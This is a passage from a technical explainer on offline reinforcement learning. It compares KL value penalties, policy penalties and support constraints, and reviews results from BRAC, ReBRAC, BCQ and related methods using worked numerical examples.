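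| ∞ (limit) | 10.63 | 9.57 | 0.001 | 9.53 |

At $\alpha = 5$, the target is very close to the correct unpenalised target of 10.8, but this is partly luck. With the right value for C, the penalty would lower the target to 9.62, because it discourages a full switch from A to B. The overestimate of C adds 1.36, so the two errors nearly cancel.

The policy does worse than the target. At this weight, $\pi_\alpha$ takes A 45% of the time, B 29% and C 26%. Its true average value is 8.50, below the behaviour policy's 10.59. At $\alpha = 10$ it takes C only about 2% of the time, so C lowers the average value only slightly.

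How much protection does the penalty give against an error at a rare action? Since $Z$ is a sum of positive terms, it is at least as large as any one of them, so for every supported action

$$V \ge Q(a) + \alpha \log \pi_b(a).$$

For C at $\alpha = 5$, the right-hand side is $Q(C) - 34.5$. If the network's value for C had been 60 instead of 40, the state value would have been at least 25.5. The protection also grows slowly as an action becomes rarer, since making C ten times rarer subtracts only another 11.5 from the right-hand side. An action with probability exactly zero contributes nothing. If the behaviour policy took A 70% of the time and B 30%, the target at $\alpha = 5$ would be 9.62 whatever the network's value for C.

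The same inequality explains why the state value approaches the highest supported Q-value as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The state value cannot exceed that Q-value, because an average of exponentials cannot exceed the largest of them. It is also at least that Q-value plus $\alpha \log \pi_b$ of the corresponding action, and this correction vanishes in the limit. In the example, the limit is 40 because the support includes C. If the behaviour policy never took C, the limit would be 12.

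When the penalty weight $\alpha$ is large, $Q/\alpha$ is small and $e^{Q/\alpha}$ is close to $1 + Q/\alpha$. The state value then approaches the average of the Q-values under the behaviour policy, and $\pi_\alpha$ approaches $\pi_b$. As $\alpha$ increases, the target moves continuously from the value of the best supported action to the value of the behaviour policy.

### Why repeated updates converge

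These calculations treat the Q-values in $s'$ as given, but they are themselves the product of earlier updates. For repeated updates, the relevant object is the operator that replaces every Q-value by its expected target:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \pi_b(a'\mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}\Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward. A Q-function that $\mathcal{T}$ leaves unchanged is a fixed point, where every estimate agrees with its target.

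If two Q-functions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, differ by at most $\Delta$ at every supported pair, then $Q_1 \le Q_2 + \Delta$ at those pairs. Raising Q-values never lowers the state value, and adding $\Delta$ to all of them multiplies $Z$ by $e^{\Delta/\alpha}$, which adds $\Delta$ to $\alpha \log Z$. So the state value from $Q_1$ is at most $\Delta$ above the one from $Q_2$, and by the same argument at most $\Delta$ below. Averaging over next states cannot enlarge this difference, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, so after one update the two functions differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$.

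An operator with this property is a $\gamma$-contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to that point from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial error of 100 is guaranteed to fall below 1 after 44 updates, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ this is guaranteed only after 459.

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove the contraction for a broad class of penalties, with the same factor $\gamma$ as the ordinary Bellman operator. The penalty does not itself speed up convergence. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) extends the result for the KL penalty to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The proof treats each distribution over actions as a single action, with the KL divergence as its penalty.

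The ordinary operator is a contraction too, but $\mathcal{T}$ also protects an offline learner because its sum gives unsupported actions a weight of zero. Ordinary Q-learning instead takes its maximum over all actions. Every Q-value that affects a regularised target therefore belongs to a supported pair, and with enough data every such pair has its own updates.

We can therefore restrict the operator to supported state-action pairs and apply the contraction argument there. The fixed point on those pairs doesn't depend on any value outside the support. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for a related operator that also uses only supported actions but does not weight them by their behaviour probabilities.

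In the two-state problem with "push" and "return", the behaviour policy always takes "return" in the second state, so the regularised value there is the Q-value of "return". The fixed point has the correct values for both recorded pairs, even if the learner has copied a high value to "push" in the second state.

This argument requires the exact behaviour policy. If an estimate of the policy gives an unseen action a small positive probability, that action's value re-enters the target. The argument also assumes that values are stored in a table. Fitting a network to the targets can enlarge differences that the operator reduced, so the contraction does not rule out the divergence that Yue and colleagues observed.

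The contraction argument works for any divergence, not only KL, because the best penalised value in a state cannot fall when Q-values rise, and it increases by exactly $\Delta$ when they all increase by $\Delta$. But fewer divergences make the target independent of Q-values for unsupported actions. A Wasserstein distance or maximum mean discrepancy usually stays finite when a policy moves to an unseen action, so a large enough overestimate of that action's value can outweigh the penalty and raise the target.

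### Bounds on the regularised optimum

Write $V_\alpha$ for the state value at the fixed point and $V_\alpha^\pi$ for the penalised value of a policy $\pi$. Geist and colleagues show that $V_\alpha$ is the best penalised value that any policy achieves, so $V_\alpha(s) \ge V_\alpha^\pi(s)$ for every policy $\pi$ and state $s$. Each choice of $\pi$ therefore gives a lower bound on $V_\alpha$.

Begin with the behaviour policy. Its divergence from itself is zero, so its penalised value equals its true value, and

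$$V_\alpha(s) \ge V^{\pi_b}(s).$$

The optimal regularised value $V_\alpha$ is never below the true value of the behaviour policy. The true value of $\pi_\alpha$ is $V_\alpha$ plus the penalties subtracted along the way, which are never negative. With exact values, $\pi_\alpha$ therefore does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every state, whatever the penalty weight.

Next compare with an optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the original problem. Let $K$ be its largest KL divergence from the behaviour policy in any state. Its penalty is at most $\alpha K$ now, $\gamma\alpha K$ one step later, and so on, which adds up to $\alpha K/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

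$$V_\alpha(s) \ge V^*(s) - \frac{\alpha K}{1-\gamma}.$$

When the optimal policy is deterministic, its divergence in a state is $\log(1/\pi_b)$ for the action it takes. If the behaviour policy takes the best action at least 30% of the time in every state, $K$ is at most 1.20. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is then at most 12. It may be far smaller, since the bound uses the largest divergence at every step, while the learner may need to depart from the data only occasionally.

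If the optimal policy takes an action outside the support, $K$ is infinite and the bound gives no information. This is a real limitation, because the regularised optimum never takes such an action and so may miss an arbitrarily large reward. The argument still works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$. If we choose the best policy within the support, the bound is finite whenever there are finitely many states and actions, and it implies that the regularised optimum's value approaches that policy's value as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

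Geist and colleagues have a similar bound that uses the range of the penalty over all policies. For a KL penalty, that range is infinite if the behaviour policy gives zero probability to any action, even a useless one. The bound above depends only on the actions an optimal policy needs. In a state like $s'$ in the example, it uses a penalty of $\ln(1/0.300) = 1.20$ for taking B, while a bound over all policies would use 6.91 because of C.

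Both comparisons concern the exact fixed point, so they do not contradict the example at $\alpha = 5$, where the policy's true value of 8.50 was below the behaviour policy's 10.59. That policy was computed from a learned value of 40 for C instead of the correct 2, and the guarantee does not cover policies computed from wrong Q-values.

### A different objective

Besides correcting estimation errors, a regularised target changes the problem being solved, because each step now earns the reward minus the penalty. The solution can therefore differ from that of the original problem even when every estimate is exact. Geist and colleagues state this as a consequence of regularisation.

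Suppose the learner in the example knows all three true values, 10, 12 and 2. At $\alpha = 5$, the best regularised policy takes A 61% of the time and B 39%. It earns 10.78 on average, slightly more than the behaviour policy's 10.59 but less than the 12 it would earn by always taking B. More data would not close this gap, because the learner's values already have no estimation error. Xiao and colleagues make the practical version of this objection, that a KL penalty can give a poor policy when the behaviour policy is poor.

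In the online setting, Fox and colleagues let the penalty fade as the agent gathers experience, so that its negative effect is not permanent. An offline learner has less reason to let the penalty fade, since more updates on the same dataset add no information about a rare action.

The size of the change depends on how $\alpha$ compares with the rewards. If every reward doubles, the Q-values double, and $\alpha$ must also double to keep the same policy. Haarnoja and colleagues note the same dependence in soft actor-critic, where a badly chosen weight can severely reduce performance. Jaques and colleagues instead divide the reward by a constant and give the KL divergence a weight of 1, so the constant has the role of $\alpha$.

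The penalty can be especially harmful when a reward requires many successive departures from the data. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it takes the right action 50 times in a row, and the behaviour policy takes the right action 30% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is worth 0.61 at the start. A policy that always takes the right action has a divergence of 1.20 at each of the 50 steps, for a total discounted penalty of about $47.6\alpha$. Unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.013, this policy has a negative penalised value at the start, which is lower than the value of copying the behaviour policy, even though the behaviour policy almost never earns the reward.

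## Penalising the target compared with penalising only the policy

An agent that has to depart from the data fifty times in a row pays the value penalty fifty times. One way to avoid this cost is to leave the penalty out of the target and apply it only when training the policy. Wu and colleagues compare the two designs within BRAC, their framework for behaviour-regularised actor-critic methods. Both designs train the policy to maximise

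$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi_b(\cdot\mid s))$$

in the states of the dataset. The subtracted term is the policy penalty. If it is the only penalty, the critic trains towards the ordinary actor-critic target. With the value penalty as well, the critic trains towards the regularised target, which also subtracts $\gamma \alpha D$ for the policy's departure in $s'$.

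A policy penalty alone affects the target only by changing which next action the policy selects. A value penalty also subtracts a penalty from the target for how far that choice departs from the behaviour policy. Bootstrapping propagates this penalty to earlier Q-values, so each Q-value includes the penalties for all later departures.

### The two targets in the three-action example

With $\alpha = 5$ and the same learned values, both designs give the same policy in $s'$. This policy takes C 26% of the time, and the average learned value of its actions is 18.39. With the policy penalty alone, the target is $0.9 \times 18.39 = 16.55$. The policy's divergence from the behaviour policy is 1.24, so the value penalty subtracts 6.19 from the state value. This lowers the target to $0.9 \times 12.19 = 10.97$, compared with the correct target of 10.8.

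The policy's true average value in $s'$ is 8.50, so the error at C adds 8.90 to both targets. The value penalty then subtracts about 5.6.

The difference affects the choice in $s$. Suppose $s$ has another action with a true and learned value of 14, and the data contain the two actions equally often. The other action is better, since 14 is more than 10.8. With the policy penalty alone, going to $s'$ has the higher learned value, and the policy chooses it 62% of the time. With both penalties, the policy chooses it 35% of the time.

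If the network had the right value for C, the policy penalty alone would give a target of 9.70, which is exactly the discounted value of what the policy earns from $s'$. Adding the value penalty would lower the target to 9.62, so in this example it adds little error when the estimates are good.

The two targets also respond differently to further errors. With the value penalty, a small rise in C's learned value raises the state value by $\pi(C)$ times as much, which is 0.26 here. Without it, the factor is

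$$\pi(C)\left[1 + \frac{Q(C) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)]}{\alpha}\right] = 0.26 \times \left[1 + \frac{40 - 18.39}{5}\right] = 1.39.$$

The second term in the brackets appears because the policy moves towards C as C's value rises. The value penalty for that move cancels this term. If C's learned value rises from 40 to 41, the target rises by 1.33 with the policy penalty alone and by 0.25 with both penalties.

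### Convergence without the value penalty

An update that turns a difference of 1 into a difference of 1.33 is not a contraction, so the convergence proof for regularised targets does not apply when only the policy is penalised. Q-values stored in a table still cannot grow without limit, because an average of Q-values never exceeds the largest of them. But the updates can have more than one fixed point.

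Suppose a state has two actions that the behaviour policy takes equally often. "Stay" earns 0.1 and returns to the same state, while "leave" earns nothing and ends the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 1$. With the policy penalty alone, if the Q-value of staying starts at 0, repeated updates bring it to 0.22, and the policy stays a little over half the time. If it starts at 5, it rises to 9.95, and the policy almost always stays. Each value is correct for its own policy, so the starting estimate determines which policy the learner ends up with. Adding the value penalty leaves a single fixed point at 0.21. Always staying would then incur a penalty of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per step, which exceeds the reward of 0.1.

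Even without the value penalty, the learned policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the behaviour policy at a fixed point with exact values. The learned policy maximises its average Q-value minus the policy penalty, and the behaviour policy's penalty is zero, so the learned policy's average Q-value is at least as high. Following the behaviour policy for one step and then switching back therefore gains nothing. Repeating the argument for more steps shows that following the behaviour policy for the whole run gains nothing either.

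### The cost of a long departure

The stay-or-leave example also shows the main argument against a value penalty. The agent again earns 1 for taking the right action fifty times in a row, and the behaviour policy takes that action 30% of the time. Here, any wrong action ends the run with no reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

With the policy penalty alone, the policy trades off the penalty in each state against the whole future reward. At the last step, the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the policy takes the right action 99.99% of the time. Nearly all of the reward passes back to the previous step. Even at the first step, the policy chooses wrongly only about 1% of the time, and it completes the whole sequence in about 90% of runs.

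With both penalties, the state value falls by about 0.12 with each step back from the end until it nears zero. Ten steps before the end, it is below 0.01. In earlier states, the policy is almost the same as the behaviour policy, so the agent almost never earns the reward.

This calculation assumes correct Q-values. If the reward at the end of the sequence were an extrapolation error, penalising only the policy would propagate that error back as fully as it would a real reward.

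### A value penalty without a policy penalty

With only a value penalty, $Q(s,a)$ contains no penalty for $a$ itself, so nothing discourages a policy that maximises only the Q-value from choosing an unseen action in the current state.

In the example, such a policy always takes C in $s'$ and earns 2, while copying the behaviour policy there would earn 10.59 on average. The penalty lowers the target for the preceding action to about 4.9, which makes the agent less likely to go to $s'$.

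Wu and colleagues' value-penalty variant avoids this by also penalising the policy. They therefore compare both penalties with the policy penalty alone, and do not test a value penalty by itself.

The gap can reappear when the trained policy is run. Following earlier work, Wu and colleagues draw ten actions from the policy at each step and execute the one with the highest Q-value. In the example, ten draws from the policy that gives C a 26% probability include C 95% of the time. With this selection step, the agent would therefore take C nearly always instead of about a quarter of the time, whichever penalties were used in training.

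### Can values keep rising under a policy constraint?

Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021) argue in *BRAC+* that Q-values can diverge even when a constraint keeps the policy close to the data. Their method builds on the variant of BRAC that does not penalise the target. It maximises the Q-value subject to a limit on the KL divergence, averaged over the states in the dataset.

Their first theorem compares the policies $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ before and after an update. Write $\Delta Q(s,a)$ for the change in the learned Q-value when the critic switches from evaluating the old policy to evaluating the new one. The theorem has two premises:

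- The old policy is never a local maximum of the average Q-value, so a policy update can always find an improvement.
- After each round of critic training, the Q-values of the behaviour policy's actions have risen enough on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[\Delta Q(s,a)] > \sup_a |\Delta Q(s,a)| \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_b)}{2}}.$$

The conclusion is that the new policy's average Q-value under the new estimates is higher than the old policy's under the old estimates. The proof adds two gains. The first comes from the first premise, that the new policy has a higher average Q-value than the old one under the old Q-function. The second is the rise in the new policy's average Q-value from the old estimates to the new ones. Pinsker's inequality limits how far averages under two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, so if the Q-values rise enough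 on average at the behaviour policy's actions, they must also rise on average at the new policy's actions.

The first premise does not fully support the step the proof bases on it. A policy at the edge of the constraint may have no permitted improvement, even though a looser constraint would allow one. This hardly matters, because the proof requires only that the update not lower the average over states. The old policy still satisfies the constraint, so the best permitted policy is at least as good on that average.

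The second premise is much harder to satisfy. In the three-action example, the divergence is 1.24, so the average rise over the behaviour policy's actions would have to exceed 79% of the largest change at any action. If C's value rose by 10, the values of A and B would have to rise by almost 8 on average. Once the divergence reaches 2, the premise cannot hold, because an average cannot exceed the largest change.

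The inequality also has the wrong constant for the cases that matter, where some values rise and others fall. The right-hand side must then double, which makes the premise impossible once the divergence reaches 0.5. The stated bound is valid if $\Delta Q$ has the same sign at every action, but a positive average then already means that no value fell, so the conclusion doesn't need the bound.

Zhang and colleagues defend the premise by arguing that, in states with little data, the gradients are so large that even a small learning rate produces the required increase. But that increase is proportional to the largest change at any action, so large gradients raise the requirement too. Even if both premises hold after every round, the theorem shows only that the values keep rising, and they could still converge to a limit.

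The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues trained their method on six D4RL locomotion datasets for 500,000 steps, with three runs per setting, and recorded the average Q-value. They report that this average diverged on the random and medium-replay datasets for Hopper and the medium dataset for Walker2d. Since they rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. The plotted averages reach roughly 20,000 on the random Hopper data and about 300 on the Walker2d data, both above that limit. On the medium-replay Hopper data they stay below 100, so the rise there could in principle be legitimate.

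The theorem probably does not explain these results. Zhang and colleagues let the divergence exceed its smallest achievable value by up to 3.0 on the two Hopper datasets and up to 1.0 on the Walker2d dataset. These limits apply to an upper bound on the divergence, averaged over states, so the divergence in a particular state could be lower. Still, limits this loose make the second premise hard to satisfy in most states. A more likely explanation is the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues describe, in which raising the value of a recorded action also raises the value of the next action in its target.

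Zhang and colleagues penalised the slope of the Q-function at the policy's actions, more strongly when the policy was further from the data, and left the target unpenalised. This prevented the divergence and improved the scores in most settings. It somewhat hurt performance on the medium-replay Hopper data, which they attribute to the loss of correct generalisation. They did not add a value penalty to the runs that diverged, so the experiment shows that a policy constraint can be insufficient, but it does not show that a value penalty would have prevented the divergence.

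### The tuned comparison in BRAC

Wu and colleagues compared the two designs on the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot, they trained an agent online until it performed modestly well, then used it to collect five datasets of a million transitions each. One dataset had no added noise. The other four added either occasional random actions or Gaussian noise, each at two levels, and an agent acting uniformly at random supplied a fifth of the transitions in each of the four.

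For each variant and body, the researchers tried six policy learning rates and five penalty weights, and chose the combination with the best average over the five datasets. They repeated the comparison with four divergence measures and averaged the results over five runs. Both designs usually improved on the half-trained agent. Adding the value penalty gave slightly better results in most cases, whichever divergence they used.

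The tuning makes this comparison fairer than one with a single fixed weight, since a weight that suits one design may not suit the other. However, the result compares the designs only at their best settings. Finding those settings required running policies in the simulator, and the variant with the value penalty was slightly more sensitive to them. Someone with only a fixed dataset might therefore do as well or better with the policy penalty alone. Wu and colleagues tested whether they could choose settings using the learned Q-values instead, but found these were a poor indicator of performance even when they had not diverged.

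The design also uses the same weight for both penalties. A small value penalty combined with a strong policy penalty might have done better than either variant, but the search did not include that combination.

The comparison tables in *BRAC+* include scores for both variants on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets. The variant with the value penalty averages 31.4 and the one without it 29.8. The variant with the penalty scores higher on eight datasets, lower on three and the same on one. Most of the differences are under five points and the tables give no spread for them, so they only weakly support the earlier result. Neither variant was reliable. On the medium-expert Hopper data, they scored 0.8 and 1.9, while behaviour cloning scored 111.9.

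### Large negative values in FOCAL

In *FOCAL*, Li, Yang and Luo (2020) found a practical drawback of value penalties in a harder setting. Their method learns from datasets for several related tasks, such as running forwards and running backwards, and then must identify a task from a small sample of recorded transitions. They took the penalties from BRAC and used whichever design worked better in each environment.

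On complex tasks such as Ant, the value penalty usually needed an extremely large weight before training converged. For the Ant task with two running directions, the weight was a million. Without any penalty, the Q-values in that task grew beyond $10^{11}$. With the value penalty, they converged, but to very large negative numbers, and the critic's gradients also became very large.

With a penalty weight of one million and a discount factor of 0.99, an estimated divergence of 0.01 at every step lowers the values by about $10^6 \times 0.01 \times 100$, or one million. The penalties can then be much larger than the rewards that the critic is supposed to distinguish. A 0.1% error in fitting a value of that size is 1,000, which is more than the discounted return in some locomotion tasks.

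In another environment, where a two-legged walker's mass and friction vary between tasks, Li and colleagues used the policy penalty alone with a weight of 50. The learned values converged to about 200, which matched the true discounted return. Without a penalty, the learned values had exceeded $10^8$.

The two results show an advantage of keeping the penalty out of the target. The critic then estimates ordinary reward, so a researcher can compare its values with the policy's returns. Under a value penalty, a very negative Q-value may reflect a large penalty weight instead. Because the results come from different environments, they do not show that a value penalty would have failed on the walker or that a policy penalty would have succeeded on Ant.

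### Removing each penalty from ReBRAC

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave the two penalties separate weights. Their method, ReBRAC, extends TD3+BC with deeper networks, layer normalisation and a value penalty, among other changes. Its policy is deterministic, and each penalty is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The policy's objective subtracts $\beta_1(\pi(s) - a)^2$, where $a$ is the recorded action in $s$. The target subtracts $\beta_2(a' - \hat{a}')^2$ from the next Q-value, where $a'$ is the policy's action in $s'$ and $\hat{a}'$ is the recorded one.

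Averaged over the recorded actions in a state, the squared distance between the policy's action and a recorded action equals the policy's squared distance from their mean plus their variance. The policy cannot change the variance, so including it in the policy's objective does not affect how the policy is optimised. In the target, the variance lowers the value of any state where the recorded actions vary, even if the policy picks their mean. The two penalty weights are also on different scales, because ReBRAC normalises the Q-values in the policy's objective but not in the target.

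To measure how much each component contributed, Tarasov and colleagues removed the components one at a time and trained four new runs on each D4RL dataset. The normalised scores were as follows.

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| Policy penalty only | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| Value penalty only | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
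| Both, with one shared weight | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |

Removing the policy penalty severely hurt performance, while removing the value penalty lowered the overall score by 0.7. Even the larger drop on AntMaze, about 3 points, is hard to distinguish from chance. In the main evaluation, scores on each of the two largest mazes had a standard deviation of about 25 between runs, which alone makes a four-run average over the six AntMaze datasets uncertain by about 3 points.

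The results for individual datasets are more mixed. For HalfCheetah, the scores and their standard deviations across runs were:

| Dataset | Both penalties | Policy penalty only | Value penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 29.9 ± 1.2 | 28.1 ± 1.6 | 31.8 ± 4.1 |
| medium | 65.3 ± 1.1 | 65.7 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 0.7 |
| medium-replay | 50.7 ± 0.6 | 50.7 ± 0.1 | 38.0 ± 27.2 |
| full-replay | 81.9 ± 1.4 | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 59.3 ± 41.3 |
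| medium-expert | 103.7 ± 3.9 | 100.5 ± 3.1 | 71.6 ± 12.3 |
| expert | 105.6 ± 1.5 | 104.2 ± 5.9 | 4.3 ± 4.3 |

With only the value penalty, the policy did well on the random and medium data and failed on the expert data. The success on random data fits the earlier finding of Kumar and colleagues, since almost no action is out-of-distribution in that data. The full-replay data contain everything an agent stored over a complete training run. The large spreads on the replay data suggest that some runs learned well and others failed completely.

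On Hopper, removing the value penalty lowered the medium-replay score from about 93 to 83, with a standard deviation of 31, and raised the expert score from about 91 to 103, with a standard deviation of 9. The penalty is very unlikely to have caused the change on the expert data. Its weight there was 0.001, and Hopper has three action dimensions that each range from −1 to 1, so the penalty was at most 0.012 per step, while an expert earns about 3 per step. Differences of ten points between these versions can therefore arise by chance.

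The tuned weights suggest that the value penalty may have a small benefit. Tarasov and colleagues tried four or five weights for the penalty on each dataset, including zero, and chose a nonzero weight on 34 of the 36 datasets. If the weight made no difference, they would have chosen a nonzero one on about 29 datasets by chance.

When Tarasov and colleagues removed one penalty, they kept the rest of the configuration, including a weight for the other penalty that had been chosen with both in place. Retuning the policy penalty might have closed the small remaining gap. The version with only the value penalty might also have done better with a larger weight, but the value penalty never applies to the action the policy is currently choosing, so it can discourage an unseen action in that state only through the network's generalisation.

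Layer normalisation may also explain why the value penalty matters so little here. Removing layer normalisation cut the overall score from 72.2 to 38.0. If it already restrains the values of actions far from the dataset, a value penalty has less to correct. BRAC did not use layer normalisation, which could be one reason Wu and colleagues saw a more consistent benefit from the penalty. Testing this would require training with both components, with each alone, and with neither.

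### ReBRAC-v2 drops the value penalty

Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) removed the value penalty in *ReBRAC-v2*, the next version of the method. Their reasons are that its effect in the earlier experiments was small and that keeping it would add another weight to tune for each environment. Tuning does matter for ReBRAC. On Adroit, the expected score is 44.1 for one randomly chosen pair of weights and 58.6 for the best of ten.

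ReBRAC-v2 averages 74.8 across fifty OGBench tasks, five in each of ten categories. The next-best method, DriftQL, averages 52.3, and the original ReBRAC averages 31.0. Tarasov and Katzschmann developed the shared configuration on six of the fifty tasks, then tuned two weights in the policy penalty using one task in each category. On the forty tasks used in neither stage, ReBRAC-v2 averages 74.1 and DriftQL averages 54.2, so the lead is not just a result of testing on the tasks used for tuning.

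This is strong evidence that a method can lead current benchmarks without a value penalty. It does not show that removing the penalty helped, because many other parts changed too, and Tarasov and Katzschmann did not try restoring the penalty. The new policy is a normalising flow, a network that can represent several distinct groups of good actions and compute the probability of each action exactly. The critic has a different architecture and loss, and training begins with separate stages for the policy and the critic. At test time, the agent draws 32 actions, adjusts them to raise their estimated values, and executes the best.

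One of their experiments removes the "critic regularisers", which are weight decay, gradient noise and dropout. Removing them lowered the average on the six development tasks from 63.7 to 62.7. These are general ways to restrain a network, so the experiment doesn't compare penalising the target with penalising only the policy. Another experiment lowers the target in a different way, by taking the minimum of several critics.

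The form of the policy penalty mattered far more. ReBRAC-v2 rewards the policy for giving recorded actions high probability and also penalises the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. Without the distance terms, the six-task average fell to 7.4, and retuning the remaining weight raised it only to 18.7. Without the probability term, the average after retuning was 57.7.

One of the largest gains over the original ReBRAC is on the large humanoid maze, where the score rises from 2.6 to 72.2. An accumulating value penalty could do the most harm on such a long task, but ReBRAC's low score could equally come from its simpler policy or critic. On the task of stacking two cubes, the score falls from 12.2 to 8.3, while another recent method, GFP, scores 40.1. Tarasov and Katzschmann suspect a problem with the critic on that task but have no conclusive explanation.

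## Staying within the support compared with staying close to the distribution

The form of the policy penalty mattered a great deal in ReBRAC-v2. Penalties differ partly in what they count as staying close to the behaviour policy. A support constraint lets the policy take any action that the behaviour policy takes, at any frequency. A distribution constraint also requires it to take each action about as often as the behaviour policy does. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers usually regard the support constraint as the least restrictive option for offline learning, since they cannot reliably judge actions outside the support.

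### A good action with a probability of 5%

Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy takes an ordinary action, worth 10, 95% of the time and a better one, worth 12, the other 5%. The learner knows both values. Under a support constraint it always takes the better action. Under a KL penalty, the probability of the better action depends on the penalty weight:

| $\alpha$ | Probability of the better action |
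|---|---|
| 5 | 7% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |

The policy takes the better action more often than not only if $\alpha$ is below 0.68.

The three-action example needs a much larger weight. C has a behaviour probability of 0.1% and a learned value of 40 instead of 2, so $\alpha$ must be above about 7.4 for the policy to take C less than 5% of the time. At that weight, the policy takes the better action in the new state only 6% of the time, so no single KL weight suits a dataset that contains both states.

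A strict support constraint fails too, because C is in the support and the learner would always take it. Excluding actions with a behaviour probability below 1% works in both states, because it removes C and keeps the better action. Nearly all practical support constraints have a threshold like this, so they still require choosing a number. They also need enough data to apply it. In 20 visits to a state, an action with a behaviour probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never appearing.

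Xiao and colleagues' in-sample softmax is a softer version that makes each supported action's probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. The behaviour probabilities then do not skew the policy, as *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) points out. With $\alpha = 5$, this policy takes the better action 60% of the time, compared with 7% under the KL penalty. In the three-action example, however, it takes C 99% of the time.

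### BCQ: choosing among likely actions

The most direct way to restrict actions is to change the maximum in the Bellman target. In the tabular version of batch-constrained Q-learning, Fujimoto and colleagues use the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. The only change from ordinary Q-learning is that the maximum skips any action the data do not contain in $s'$. The method has guarantees in deterministic environments, where one example of an action is enough to learn its outcome. In a random environment, one example can mislead. If C pays 100 one time in fifty and nothing otherwise, it is worth 2 on average, but a dataset with a single lucky example of it gives it a value of 100.

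With continuous actions, the dataset almost never contains the same state twice, so the learner cannot look up which actions occurred there. BCQ, the deep version, instead trains a generative model to produce actions like the recorded ones in a given state. It then computes the target as follows:

1. The generative model proposes $n$ actions for $s'$.
2. A second network, trained to raise the Q-value, shifts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ in each coordinate. The published value of $\Phi$ is 0.05, which is 2.5% of the range if actions run from −1 to 1.
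3. Two Q-networks estimate the value of each shifted action, and BCQ takes a weighted average that gives more weight to the lower estimate.
4. The highest of these $n$ averages becomes the value of $s'$ in the target.

The agent uses the same procedure to choose its actions. BCQ imitates the data when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when $n$ and $\Phi$ are very large.

The number of proposals therefore works as a soft threshold on how rare an action can be. If the generative model matches the behaviour policy exactly in the three-action example, and we ignore the shifts, the target averages 11.0 with 10 proposals, close to the correct 10.8. It averages 13.2 with 100 proposals and 26.7 with 1,000, because larger sets of proposals include C more often. But 10 proposals include the 5% action in the other state only 40% of the time, and it takes 45 to include it 90%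 of the time.

### Discrete BCQ and KL control on Atari

When there are only a few actions, a model can give the probability of each, and the learner can apply a threshold directly. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) defines a discrete BCQ that allows an action only if its probability, divided by that of the most likely action in the state, exceeds $\tau$. This method becomes Q-learning at $\tau = 0$ and imitation at $\tau = 1$.

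They set $\tau$ to 0.3. In the three-action example, this threshold keeps A and B, removes C, and gives the correct target of 10.8. But it also removes the better action in the other state, whose relative probability is $0.05/0.95 = 0.053$. An action with 5% probability survives this rule only if no action in the state has a probability above 16.7%.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested discrete BCQ on nine Atari games. They trained an agent online for 10 million steps, then used it to collect 10 million new transitions. In 80% of episodes the agent took a random action a fifth of the time, and in the rest it almost never did. Discrete BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games, including a version of Jaques and colleagues' KL control. On most games, though, it only matched the data-collecting agent without its random actions, and they describe this as closer to robust imitation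 than to true batch reinforcement learning.

The threshold probably explains much of this. In every state, the data-collecting agent took its preferred action at least 80% of the time, so no other action could have a relative probability above 0.25. With an exact model of the behaviour policy, a threshold of 0.3 would have left BCQ only the agent's preferred action in every state. Any room to improve on those actions came from errors in the model, such as blending similar states in which the agent preferred different actions.

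KL control often did well at first and then failed as its values diverged downwards. It performed well in Enduro and Seaquest, the two games where its values did not diverge. These failures are weak evidence against KL penalties in general, because the method also took the minimum of five noisy value estimates in each target, which pushes values down, and the comparison included no version without that step. The researchers also did little tuning for any method.

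### BEAR: a restricted set of policies

Kumar and colleagues designed BEAR to be less restrictive than BCQ. In theory, it allows every policy in the set

$$\Pi_\epsilon = \{\pi : \pi(a\mid s) = 0 \text{ whenever } \pi_b(a\mid s) < \epsilon\},$$

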